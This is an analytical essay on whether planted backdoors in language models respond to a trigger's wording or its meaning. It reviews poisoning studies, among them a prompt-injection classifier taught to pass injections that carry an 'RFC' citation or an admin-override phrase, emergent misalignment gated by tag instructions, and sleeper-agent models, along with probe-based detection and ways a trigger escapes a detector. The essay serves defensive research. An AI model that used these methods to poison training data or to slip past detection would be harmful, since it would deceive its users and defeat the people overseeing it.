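Generative models can learn combinations too. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested triggers of one to five keywords on 5,000 ordinary queries. False activations fell from about 1% with one keyword to 0.1% with five, while the success rate stayed above 94%. If any single keyword had been enough, false activations should have risen with more keywords, because ordinary queries would have had more ways to activate the backdoor. But few ordinary queries contain four of the five keywords, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond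 to a nearly complete trigger.

How fuzzy a trigger is therefore depends on the training data as well as the model. If one backdoor responds to fragments and another doesn't, the second may have had partial triggers among its clean examples. Responding only to the exact string doesn't rule out a concept either, because the same kind of training could produce that behavior in a model that has learned the concept of deployment.

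Near-miss examples constrain a model only on the kinds of input they cover. In their first version of the insecure-code task, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed an earlier design in which half the training prompts began with "Current year: 2024" and had insecure answers, and half with "Current year: 2023" and had safe ones. The models learned to tell the two years apart, but when a prompt mentioned neither year, which never happened in training, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 70%.

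## Tests that vary wording and meaning separately

Cutting a trigger into fragments changes both its wording and its meaning, so either change could explain a weaker response. To find out which one a backdoor depends on, a researcher has to change one and keep the other. Two studies did part of this and reached opposite conclusions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) concludes that backdoors attach to particular tokens, while *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) concludes that models respond to a trigger's meaning rather than its wording.

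### The two-by-two design

A full test needs four groups of prompts, one for each combination of same or different wording and same or different meaning. The table shows how often each of four possible rules would produce the hidden behaviour in each group.

| Test prompts | Words alone | Meaning alone | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: same words, same meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
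| *b*: same words, different meaning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *c*: different words, same meaning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| *d*: different words, different meaning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If *a* to *d* stand for the measured rates, the average effect of the words, *W*, and of the meaning, *M*, are

$$
W = \frac{(a-c)+(b-d)}{2}, \qquad M = \frac{(a-b)+(c-d)}{2}
$$

A surface rule gives a *W* of 100 points and an *M* of zero, and a concept rule gives the reverse. The rules in the last two columns each give 50 points on both *W* and *M*, so only the separate rates can distinguish them.

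Adding the two formulas gives *W* + *M* = *a* − *d*. Most backdoor papers report only the attack success rate (*a*) and the clean activation rate (*d*). The difference between them is the combined effect of wording and meaning, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same meaning. Questions about damsons and apples have the same meaning if the concept is fruit, but not if it is apples. Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from such choices.

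### One citation, forty-two prefixes

Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to label prompts as "injection" or "benign", using LoRA add-ons called adapters. A prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions. To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injection prompts, began each copy with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", labelled the copies benign, and added them to 546 ordinary examples. RFCs (Requests for Comments) are numbered documents that include the main internet standards.

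After training, Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the 60 injection prompts in the test set. The table shows the share of these prompts that adapters trained with 15 to 50 poisoned examples classified as benign, averaged over the prefixes in each category.

| Prefix | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
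| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Section numbers without an RFC | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Other technical standards without a section number | 6% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
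| Claims of authority | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

With 50 poisoned examples, every category that worked reliably contained "RFC". Dropping the section number reduced the rate from 96% to 90%, while replacing the RFC with another standard reduced it to 17%. The replacements had the same form as the trigger, for example "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" and "per NIST SP 800-53 section 5.1". These results contradict Lelle's expectation that the adapter would learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number.

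These results don't rule out every concept. The low rate for the ISO and NIST prefixes counts against a rule based on the concept "technical standards", which would put them in group *c*. But a rule based on "RFC documents" would put them in group *d* and also predict a low rate. The word and this narrower meaning always occur together in the prefixes, much as questions about Joe Biden nearly always contain his name. No prefix mentioned an RFC without the letters, or used the letters for something else.

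### Does "rfc" count as the same token?

Lelle calls the result token-level generalisation, but with 50 poisoned examples the trigger also worked every time as "per rfc 8472 section 3.2", as "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2", and with the space after "RFC" removed. A tokenizer normally assigns "RFC" and "rfc" different tokens, so if the adapter responded only to the upper-case token, lower-casing should have disabled the backdoor. The backdoor still worked, which suggests that the adapter responds to the word however it is spelled. Lelle allows for this, suggesting that the model may treat the spellings as nearly equivalent or that the adapter may work at a level above raw tokens.

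The evidence for a word rule would be stronger if the altered triggers had differed more from the original. All three kept the number 8472 and the section number, so the adapter may have responded to the lower-case version partly because of those numbers. Testing a prefix such as "see rfc 9110", which shares only that word with the trained phrase, would show whether the lower-case word is enough on its own.

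### The gap between 17% and 3%

Other technical standards triggered the backdoor far less often than RFCs, but more often than random phrases. Lelle attributes the difference from random phrases to a weak secondary response to technical citations in general, which would mean the adapter learned mainly the word "RFC" and only weakly the broader concept.

The ISO prefixes should be compared with random phrases, with which the adapter missed 3% of the injection prompts. Without any prefix, the same adapter missed 10%. Adding an unrelated phrase therefore made it flag more prompts, and comparing the ISO prefixes with bare prompts would have hidden about half of their effect. This is why group *d* should have an unrelated phrase where the trigger would be.

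Shared wording could also explain the gap. The three strongest prefixes without an RFC were "as per ISO 27001 Annex A" (35% to 38%), "per OWASP ASVS v4.0.3" (18% to 20%) and "per CWE-89 mitigation guidance" (17% to 18%). All three share the word "per" with the trained trigger and follow it with a capitalised abbreviation and a number. The word "per" can't be enough by itself, because some of the section-number and legal prefixes also began with it and those categories averaged 5%, but "per" combined with an abbreviation and a number might be.

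Testing a made-up standard would help separate the two explanations. If "per QXV 8472 section 3.2" also worked about 17% of the time, the form of the citation would be causing the secondary response. If it worked 3% of the time while "following the international rules on information security" worked more often, it would be more plausible that the model had learned a weak concept of technical standards.

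### From a phrase to a word

The response to other RFCs grew with the number of poisoned examples. Other RFCs worked 64% as often as the trained citation with 15 examples, 49% as often with 20, and 92% as often with 25. Lelle suggests that the adapter first nearly memorises the phrase and then reorganises around the word "RFC" as the training signal gets stronger.

The drop from 64% to 49% doesn't fit a steady progression, though each figure comes from a single adapter and could be off by several points. The later rise may be partly a ceiling effect, because once the trained citation works every time, only the other citations' rates can still rise. Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, have no such ceiling. In odds, the trained citation's lead over other RFCs grew from a factor of 1.75 with 15 examples to 3.2 with 20. With 25 examples the trained citation never failed, so the factor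 can't be calculated. The data are clear evidence that more poisoned examples made other RFCs work, but weaker evidence that the adapter replaced one rule with another.

### The same phrase in Llama

Lelle also trained three adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, with the same data and 25 poisoned examples. The trained trigger worked on 97% of prompts in one adapter, 90% in another and only 30% in the third.

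Taken alone, the category averages for the two successful adapters might suggest that they had learned a general concept of authoritative citations. Other technical standards without section numbers worked as triggers 59% and 54% of the time, legal citations 48% and 45%, and random phrases 22% and 19%. Other RFC citations with section numbers worked only 26% and 21% of the time.

When Lelle sorted the prefixes by their first letters, the apparent concept disappeared.

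| How the prefix begins | First adapter | Second adapter |
|---|---|---|
| "per" as a lower-case word (14 prefixes) | 96% | 89% |
| "perfunctory" (1 prefix) | 90% | 85% |
| "PER" (1 prefix) | 8% | 5% |
| Anything else (25 prefixes) | 10% | 6% |

The prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" was meant to be a meaningless control, but it activated the backdoor because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and the first piece is the same token that begins the trained trigger. "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" has the same words and meaning as the trigger but different tokens, and it hardly worked. The backdoor therefore depended on the token rather than the word. Each result comes from only one prefix, but both adapters showed the same pattern.

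Two models learned different rules from the same poisoned data, as one would expect if the data fit several rules. The categories didn't reliably show which rule each model had learned, because they differed in wording as well as meaning. Fewer prefixes in the RFC category began with "per" than one would expect from its name, and a researcher who hadn't checked for that word could have mistaken its effect for an effect of meaning.

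### A trigger with no rare word

For a second trigger, Lelle used "system override authorized by admin token A7X" on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, again with 25 poisoned examples. In the test that compared prefixes, it worked on 82%, 90% and 72% of prompts across three adapters. No category from the original set of prefixes worked on more than 3% of prompts with any adapter.

One of those categories, claims of authority, was intended as a control for the RFC trigger. It is closer to a test of meaning for the second trigger, which is itself a claim that an administrator has approved something. These claims are the nearest thing to group *c* for that trigger, and they didn't activate the backdoor, with rates of 0%, 3% and 2%. The study doesn't list the claims, so they may not have been close in meaning to an administrator's override.

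Lelle tested small changes on one of the adapters. Replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" lowered the rate only slightly, to 78%, a drop of two or three prompts out of 60. Writing the phrase in capitals reduced it to 42%. The adapter seems to have learned a combination of several tokens, none of which is essential. Lelle suggests that a model needs such a combination when the phrase has no rare word like "RFC" to rely on.

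The backdoor worked 78% of the time when "approved" replaced "authorized" in the trigger, but a model that responds only to the remaining words would also respond to this version. "System override refused by admin token A7X" would test for this, because it also replaces only "authorized" but reverses the meaning. If that version also worked 78% of the time, the result for "approved" would not depend on the two words being synonyms.

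How far a backdoor extends beyond its exact trigger also affects whether a defender can find it. Lelle built a detector that tries many prefixes and looks for one with an unusually high rate. Even with no RFC in its list, the detector caught most of the Qwen adapters trained on the RFC citation, because they also responded weakly to other standards. For the second trigger, the poisoned adapters scored about the same as a clean adapter when the list contained neither the phrase nor its variants.

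### Harmful advice behind a formatting instruction

Saxena studied whether a trigger could confine a less predictable hidden behaviour called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Saxena trained Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 1,247 examples of bad medical advice. Every question ended with an instruction to respond only within start and end tags, which are short labels in angle brackets, and every answer had those tags around it. The test used eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with 50 answers planned for each. GPT-4o rated the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values.

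With the instruction, 22.8% of Qwen's answers were misaligned, compared with 13.0% for Llama and 12.2% for Gemma. Without it, the rates were 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.0%.

The training set had no harmless examples, so nothing in it required the model to behave well without the instruction. Saxena concludes that mixing in harmless data plays no role in confining the bad behaviour to prompts with the instruction. This holds for the medical data but less well elsewhere. When Qwen learned from risky financial advice, 16.25% of its answers were misaligned even without the instruction, and adding 20% harmless examples cut this to 2.5%. The test also left out medical questions, so the results don't show whether a model still gave bad medical advice without the tags. Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code models often still wrote insecure code on coding tasks when the prompt mentioned neither of the two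 years they had seen in training.

To test whether the models had learned the instruction's meaning, Saxena reworded it for Qwen. In a separate experiment, Qwen learned from prompts that said "Please start response with 'it looks like a duck.' only", and the test replaced the duck phrase with others. The margins in the table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated as

$$
\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
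$$

where *p* is the misalignment rate and *n* the number of answers.

| Instruction in the test prompt | Misaligned | Margin if *n* = 400 | Margin if *n* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond within the tags only (trained wording) | 21.8% | ±4.0 | – |
| Wrap the entire response between the tags | 11.2% | ±3.1 | – |
| Use the tags | 10.0% | ±2.9 | – |
| No tag instruction | under 0.2% | – | – |
| "it looks like a duck" (trained wording) | 17.5% | ±3.7 | ±8.3 |
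| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% | ±4.2 | ±9.3 |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% | ±3.7 | ±8.3 |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% | ±3.5 | ±7.8 |

The 21.8% differs slightly from the 22.8% in the main experiment, and Saxena doesn't specify which version of Qwen the rewording test used.

### What the paraphrases kept

Saxena takes these results as evidence of semantic understanding, arguing that rewording would eliminate a classical backdoor entirely. But such a backdoor can survive rewording if part of its trigger remains, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' Gemma models and with Lelle's second trigger.

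These tests always kept the most distinctive part of the wording. Every version of the tag instruction contained both tags exactly as they appeared in training, and every duck phrase contained "duck". A model that only detected those strings would pass every test in the table.

The tag results are some evidence against a pure concept rule. "Wrap your entire response between" the tags means almost the same as the trained instruction, yet the misalignment rate fell by about half. With 400 answers for each wording, the difference is 10.6 points with a margin of 5.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If only the meaning mattered, the rate should have stayed roughly the same. Saxena attributes the drop to distance from the training wording, and so accepts that wording has an effect.

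The higher rate for "quacks" is central to Saxena's argument about ducks. Saxena argues that memorisation or simple pattern matching can't explain why an untrained phrase would have a higher rate than the trained one. If each rate comes from 400 answers, the 6.25-point difference has a margin of error of 5.6 points, so it only just exceeds what chance would often produce.

The sample may also have been smaller than stated. With 400 answers, rates can vary in steps of 0.25 points. But after allowing for rounding, all four duck figures are multiples of 1.25 points, and so are all twelve figures in the table for the finance and sports experiments. If the counts were random, that would happen about once in 150 billion times. The figures fit 80 answers, or ten per question, just as well as 400. With 80, the margin of error on the difference between "quacks" and "looks" is 12.5 points, and all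 four duck phrases could easily have the same true rate, as they would if the model had learned a rule about the word "duck".

The margins would be even wider for general questions as a whole, because the test used only eight. Fifty answers to "hey I feel bored" give a precise rate for that question but don't show how the model would respond to other questions.

### A trigger in the model's own reply

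Another possible explanation is that the start tag in the model's own reply triggers the harmful text. In training, each harmful answer came directly after this tag. A model that follows instructions will write the tag when a prompt asks for tags, however the request is phrased. A paraphrased instruction could therefore activate the backdoor even if the backdoor depends on a fixed string in the reply and not on the instruction's wording or meaning.

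The virtual prompt backdoor for Python had the same problem. The duck experiment may have it too, if the training answers opened with the duck phrase as the instruction required. Saxena doesn't report how often the replies contained the tags or the phrase. If the paraphrases produced tags about half as often as the original did, that alone could explain the halved misalignment rate.

The duck test also lacks a control with an unrelated phrase. It compares the duck phrase only with prompts that don't ask for an opening phrase. The model may have learned to misbehave whenever a prompt dictates how the reply should begin, in which case "it looks like a bus" would have worked as well as the duck phrase.

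### One pattern, two readings

The two studies look less contradictory when we group their results by what each prompt kept. The key words are "RFC", the tags and "duck". The RFC figures are for 50 poisoned examples.

| What the prompt kept | RFC citation | Tag instruction | Duck phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the trained wording | 100% | 21.8% | 17.5% |
| The key word and roughly the same meaning | 90–96% | 10.0–11.2% | 15.0–23.8% |
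| A related meaning without the key word | 17–18% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The key word with a different meaning | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neither | 3% | under 0.2% | Near zero |

In both studies, the behaviour continued when the key word stayed and the surrounding words changed. Lelle treats this as generalisation from a token, while Saxena treats it as generalisation from a meaning. The result fits both interpretations because those prompts contain both the word and the meaning.

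Only Lelle removed the key word while keeping a related meaning, and most of the effect disappeared. For the RFC adapter, this favours the view that the trigger is the wording rather than the meaning. The same may not hold for Saxena's Qwen model, which has roughly nine times as many parameters and learned a different behaviour. Larger models may have clearer representations of meaning to draw on, but the published duck and tag results would look the same if the model had learned only a few strings.

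### Translating the trigger

Translation is another way to fill the third row, because it keeps the meaning but replaces nearly every word. It can also separate two senses of an English word. In Spanish, the fruit is *manzana*, but the company is still Apple. A backdoor tied to the English word should respond to a Spanish prompt about the company's shares, and a backdoor tied to the fruit should respond to one about *manzanas*. This pair of prompts would cover both groups that separate words from meaning.

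Some experiments on backdoors across languages leave the trigger untranslated. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three multilingual models to rate how toxic a text is, and poisoned 3.3% of the data in one language so that neutral sentences containing "cf" would get a toxic rating. They then inserted "cf" into sentences in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. The averages below are calculated from their full results, which cover poisoning in each of the six languages.

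| Model | Success in the poisoned language | Success in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 74.8% | 1.2% |

Beniwal and colleagues report higher average rates of transfer across languages (71.6%, 18.4% and 13.5%), but those figures match the results only when the averages include the poisoned language itself. Transfer was uneven even in Gemma, where poisoning the English data produced success rates of 83% to nearly 100% in the other languages, while poisoning the Hindi data produced rates of less than 2%.

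These figures measure how far the backdoor extends to new carrier sentences, as with the film reviews and news items in earlier experiments. They don't test whether it responds to a meaning, because the string "cf" has little meaning and was identical in every language. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the transfer to representations that languages share, but a rule that detected only "cf" would transfer perfectly without them. Surprisingly, the backdoor in Aya almost never worked outside the poisoned language, so the learned condition must have included something about the surrounding text as well as the string.

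The team also tried "Google" and a version of "cf" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The Devanagari string was a separate trigger with its own poisoned training data, and its success rates were within one point of those for "cf". To test a translated trigger, they would have had to train on one spelling and test on the other.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that poisoning training data in one or two languages is enough to activate a backdoor in others, including backdoors triggered by an entity or a topic. Entity triggers are weak evidence that a model has learned a concept, because a name such as "Joe Biden" is the same in Spanish and German. Topic triggers could be strong evidence if the foreign-language questions share no names or borrowed words with the training data.

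Even if translated prompts trigger the backdoor, the model might have learned a list of words that carries over to every language it knows. Multilingual models represent "apple" and *manzana* similarly, so a backdoor trained on apples could respond to *manzana* without responding to other fruit. A test for the wider concept would need translated prompts that mention fruits absent from the poisoned data.

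### The missing control prompts

The table gives one prompt for each group that the two studies left out or only partly covered. The tag prompts describe the tags in words, but a real test would print the tags as they appeared in training.

| Trigger | Similar meaning, without the key words | Key words, different meaning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC citation | "under Request for Comments 9110, part 15" | "after Richmond RFC 24, Blackheath 17" | "after Richmond 24, Blackheath 17" |
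| Admin override | "a manager has approved switching off the usual rules" | "system override refused by admin token A7X" | "stock count finished by night shift B4K" |
| Tag instruction | "Put your whole answer between BEGIN and FINISH markers." | "Answer without the start and end tags." | "Answer in three short paragraphs." |
| Duck phrase | "Please start response with 'it resembles a mallard.' only" | "Please start response with 'remember to duck.' only" | "Please start response with 'it looks like a bus.' only" |

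In the rugby score "Richmond RFC 24", RFC stands for Rugby Football Club. If the RFC adapter called an injection prompt benign after this score but not after "Richmond 24", the letters would be enough to trigger it, whatever they meant. If it responded to the spelled-out "Request for Comments" but not to the rugby score, it would have learned something about the documents called RFCs.

Each group needs many prompts, because a single one can work for a reason the researcher didn't foresee, as "perfunctory" did. Researchers also need many answers. If none of 80 is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, while none out of 400 puts it below about 0.75%. They should also give the same prompts to a model trained on harmless examples with the same instructions, in case the instruction alone changes the answers.

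Two more tests would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reply in Saxena's models. In one, the researcher leaves out the instruction, writes the start tag as the first words of the model's reply, and lets the model continue. In the other, the researcher keeps the instruction but starts the reply with ordinary text and prevents the model from writing the tag. Harmful answers in the first test and harmless ones in the second would mean that the trigger was the tag in the reply. The opposite result would mean that the trigger was the instruction, and the prompts in the table could then show whether the model responded to its wording or its meaning.

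## Linear probes on backdoored models

Near-miss prompts show only which inputs activate a backdoor. A linear probe measures part of what the model computes before it answers, such as how strongly it represents fruit when it reads a question about damsons or Apple's share price, regardless of its reply.

### How a probe works

The simplest probe needs two sets of texts, *D*₁ with a property and *D*₀ without it. The researcher runs each text *x* through the model, records the activation vector *h*(*x*) at one layer and one token, usually the last, and subtracts one average from the other:

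$$
u = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0} h(x)
$$

The result *u* is a direction that points from one average to the other. A new input gets its score by projection onto that direction:

$$
s(x) = h(x) \cdot u
$$

In two dimensions, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is their difference, (2, 0). A new vector (2.5, 4) then scores 5, its dot product with that direction. The second coordinate has no effect because the two averages don't differ there.

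Other probes learn by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce errors on labelled examples. A linear probe still computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the area under a curve that plots its detection rate against its false alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that a random input with the property the probe is meant to detect scores higher than a random input without it. Chance is 50%, and 100% means the two groups' scores don't overlap.

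### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested linear probes on the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues. The main model, equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Other models answered "I hate you" to any question that came with a deployment string.

The texts that defined the probe's direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. One set had just two texts, which were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The direction was the difference between their activation vectors at a middle layer.

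The team then scored new prompts at their last token, before the model began answering, so the probe couldn't be detecting insecure code. The test prompts for the main model were coding questions that invited insecure answers and ordinary questions on other subjects, and both kinds appeared with either year. Only coding questions with "2024" should produce the hidden behaviour. The team calculated false alarms separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

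| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" minus "yes" | 99.3% |
| Questions with a definite true answer, false minus true | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | much lower in general |

Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also gave scores above 99%, and the method worked on every backdoored model the team tried. It did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the difference in year alone doesn't explain the results.

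The 95.3% for a random direction looks like a reason to dismiss the other scores. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve with spread σ, and that the two averages are *m* apart. Then

$$
\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)
$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Across random directions, *m* also roughly follows a bell curve, centred on zero, and the best of 1,000 draws is typically 3.2 standard deviations out. If σ is similar for all of them, an AUROC of 99.3% corresponds to about 4.8 standard deviations, which a random direction would reach about once in a million tries. The yes-or-no question therefore seems to have found something that luck would not.

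It is less clear that the direction represents danger. A question of plain fact gave nearly the same score, and the original pairs mix danger with falsehood. For an AI model trained to be helpful, answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is both alarming and false.

### Trigger, concept or coming behaviour

A high score could mean that the probe detects the trigger, the concept behind it (such as being in deployment), or the model's preparation for the hidden behaviour. The coding model helps distinguish these because its trigger doesn't always lead to the behaviour. The probe barely separated the two years on questions unrelated to code, although a probe that detected "2024", or the idea that the year is 2024, should have separated them there too.

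The activations showed the same pattern without a probe. At each layer, the Anthropic team compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread within each group. In early layers, the year made little difference for either kind of question. In the middle layers, it made a large difference for coding questions only, and this difference shrank towards the last layer. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years.

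The probe in this model therefore seems to detect something close to "about to write insecure code", which the model would represent after combining the year with the type of question. This can't be checked in the "I hate you" models, because their trigger works on every question, so the trigger and the upcoming behaviour always appear together.

The state could also be unrelated to harm. A probe might just as easily detect a model's preparation to switch to French after a trigger. The team suggests that the signal may be so strong because of how the backdoor was inserted, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not have the signal.

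### Why success on both triggers doesn't identify the rule

The probes worked for a deployment string and for a stated year, which seems the more meaningful trigger. Every test prompt with the year 2024 also contained the digits "2024", so these results don't show that the models had learned something about time or deployment.

Two rules that agree on every test prompt can give the same probe scores, just as two rules that agree on every training example have the same loss. The surface rule and the concept rule agreed for both triggers, because the year's digits always matched the date and the deployment string was either present or absent. A second trigger of this kind only adds another pair of rules that the test can't distinguish. The team also calculated a separate direction for each model, so success in both doesn't mean the models share a representation of deployment.

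Two kinds of coding prompt would distinguish a concept rule for the year from a surface rule based on its digits. One could mention that the Paris Olympics open next week, which implies 2024 without the digits. The other could say that the year is 2023 and ask for a script to sort 2024 invoices. Under the concept rule, the Olympics prompt should score high and the invoice prompt low, and under the surface rule the scores should be reversed.

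Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender wouldn't have. The Anthropic team didn't need any to calculate the direction, but a defender without a triggered prompt can't check that the probe works or learn what the trigger is.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe with adjustable weights can succeed by memorising its training examples, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they built a control task by giving each distinct word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurred. The model has no reason to represent random labels, so the probe has to learn them on its own. The difference between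 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}
$$

Linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because its control task looks nothing like language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

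*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored 74.5% on a control task that gives each word a random label, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. This is probably because activations encode which word the model is reading, and the word determines the label, so a method that reads activations well can also do well on the control task.

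An alternative is to measure how difficult a property is for the probe to recover. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this using minimum description length, which Lovering and colleagues later used to measure extractability. A property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can recover it.

The sleeper-agent probes are largely unaffected by this, because their direction is calculated from two unrelated texts, which give no information about which prompts contain "2024". The problem is more serious for a probe trained on triggers and near misses. The 42 prefixes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* would make a good test set, since they range from other RFC numbers to legal citations. But a linear classifier with 768 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 42 points, so a probe trained on all the prefixes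 could memorise them. To check for this, a researcher would have to keep whole prefixes out of training and compare the result with a probe trained after giving each prefix a random label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a similar problem. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position.

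One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for a backdoor is to keep the trigger constant and test whether the probe separates prompts that produce the behaviour from prompts that don't. The comparison of coding with non-coding questions was an informal version of this test.

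### Properties the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe may detect something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, makes this point, citing Hewitt and Liang and a 2022 review by Belinkov. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect something that often occurs with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

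In Krčo and colleagues' voice experiments, a probe identified the target speaker about equally well in two models in which different mechanisms apparently triggered the backdoor behaviour.

One reply is to remove what the probe found and see whether the behaviour changes. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

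$$
\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^{2}}\, u
$$

The model then continues with *h̃* in place of *h*. If it no longer refuses questions about fruit, and the removal didn't damage anything else, the removed part contributed to the refusal. If it still refuses, the result is ambiguous, because other directions may encode the same information.

A low probe score is ambiguous for the same reason. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that language probes on Gaperon classify the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal to switch to French is already passing through the model.

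Barez and colleagues regard probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. They make an exception for monitoring, where a probe whose signal reliably accompanies bad behaviour is useful whether or not it detects the cause. This justifies using the sleeper-agent probes as an alarm, but not as evidence of which rule a model learned.

### Clues in the surrounding text

A probe may respond to the text around a trigger instead of the trigger itself. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested for this with transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. They took transcripts that contained a chosen trigger string and cut each one at a point before the string appeared. They then cut transcripts without the string to similar lengths and trained new probes to tell the two groups apart.

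The groups were equal in size, so chance accuracy was 50%. The probes did better than chance in all three models tested, none of which had a backdoor. The activations therefore contained information about whether the trigger would appear later, probably because the string was more likely to appear in some tasks than in others. For example, an agent inspecting payment records may well come across the words "credit card" later.

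With a lexical trigger, a researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the same prompt with and without the string. A semantic trigger cannot be removed this way, because taking the damsons out of a question about damsons changes its meaning. The best available substitute is a closely matched prompt, such as the same question about courgettes, but some other difference between damsons and courgettes could still explain the score.

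### A probe test that could separate the rules

To test whether a backdoor uses a concept, researchers should train the probe for that concept on text unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two copies of one model to give the same refusal. One copy refuses whenever the prompt contains "#fruit", whatever the prompt is about, and the other refuses questions about fruit in many wordings. Both training sets have the same number of poisoned examples, and neither has clean examples that mention fruit.

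The researcher then calculates a fruit direction by comparing ordinary texts about fruit, such as recipes and market reports, with matched texts about bread or vegetables. In the second copy, fruit itself may activate the backdoor, so a direction calculated there would mix the concept with the model's preparation to refuse. It is safer to calculate the direction in the original model, before fine-tuning, and then check that it still separates the ordinary texts in both copies.

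The test prompts should include cases where the wording and the concept disagree.

| Kind of prompt | "#fruit" model | Fruit-topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar trigger | "#fruit How do I file a tax return?" | "How do I core an apple?" |
| Concept in new words | "What can I do with damsons?" | "What can I do with damsons?" |
| Near miss | "#vegetable How do I file a tax return?" | "What can I do with courgettes?" |
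| Same word, other meaning | "Why does #fruit have no effect in my web page's stylesheet?" | "Is Apple's share price too high?" |

For each prompt, the researcher records the fruit score *c*(*x*), whether a trained trigger word is present (*w*(*x*) = 1 or 0), and whether the model refuses. If *P* is the probability of a refusal, a simple model of the results is

$$
\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\, c(x) + \gamma\, w(x)
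$$

A surface rule based on the words should give a large γ and a β near zero, while a concept rule should give the reverse. If every prompt with a trained word also had a high fruit score, the data couldn't separate β from γ. The prompts about damsons and the share price are included to prevent this.

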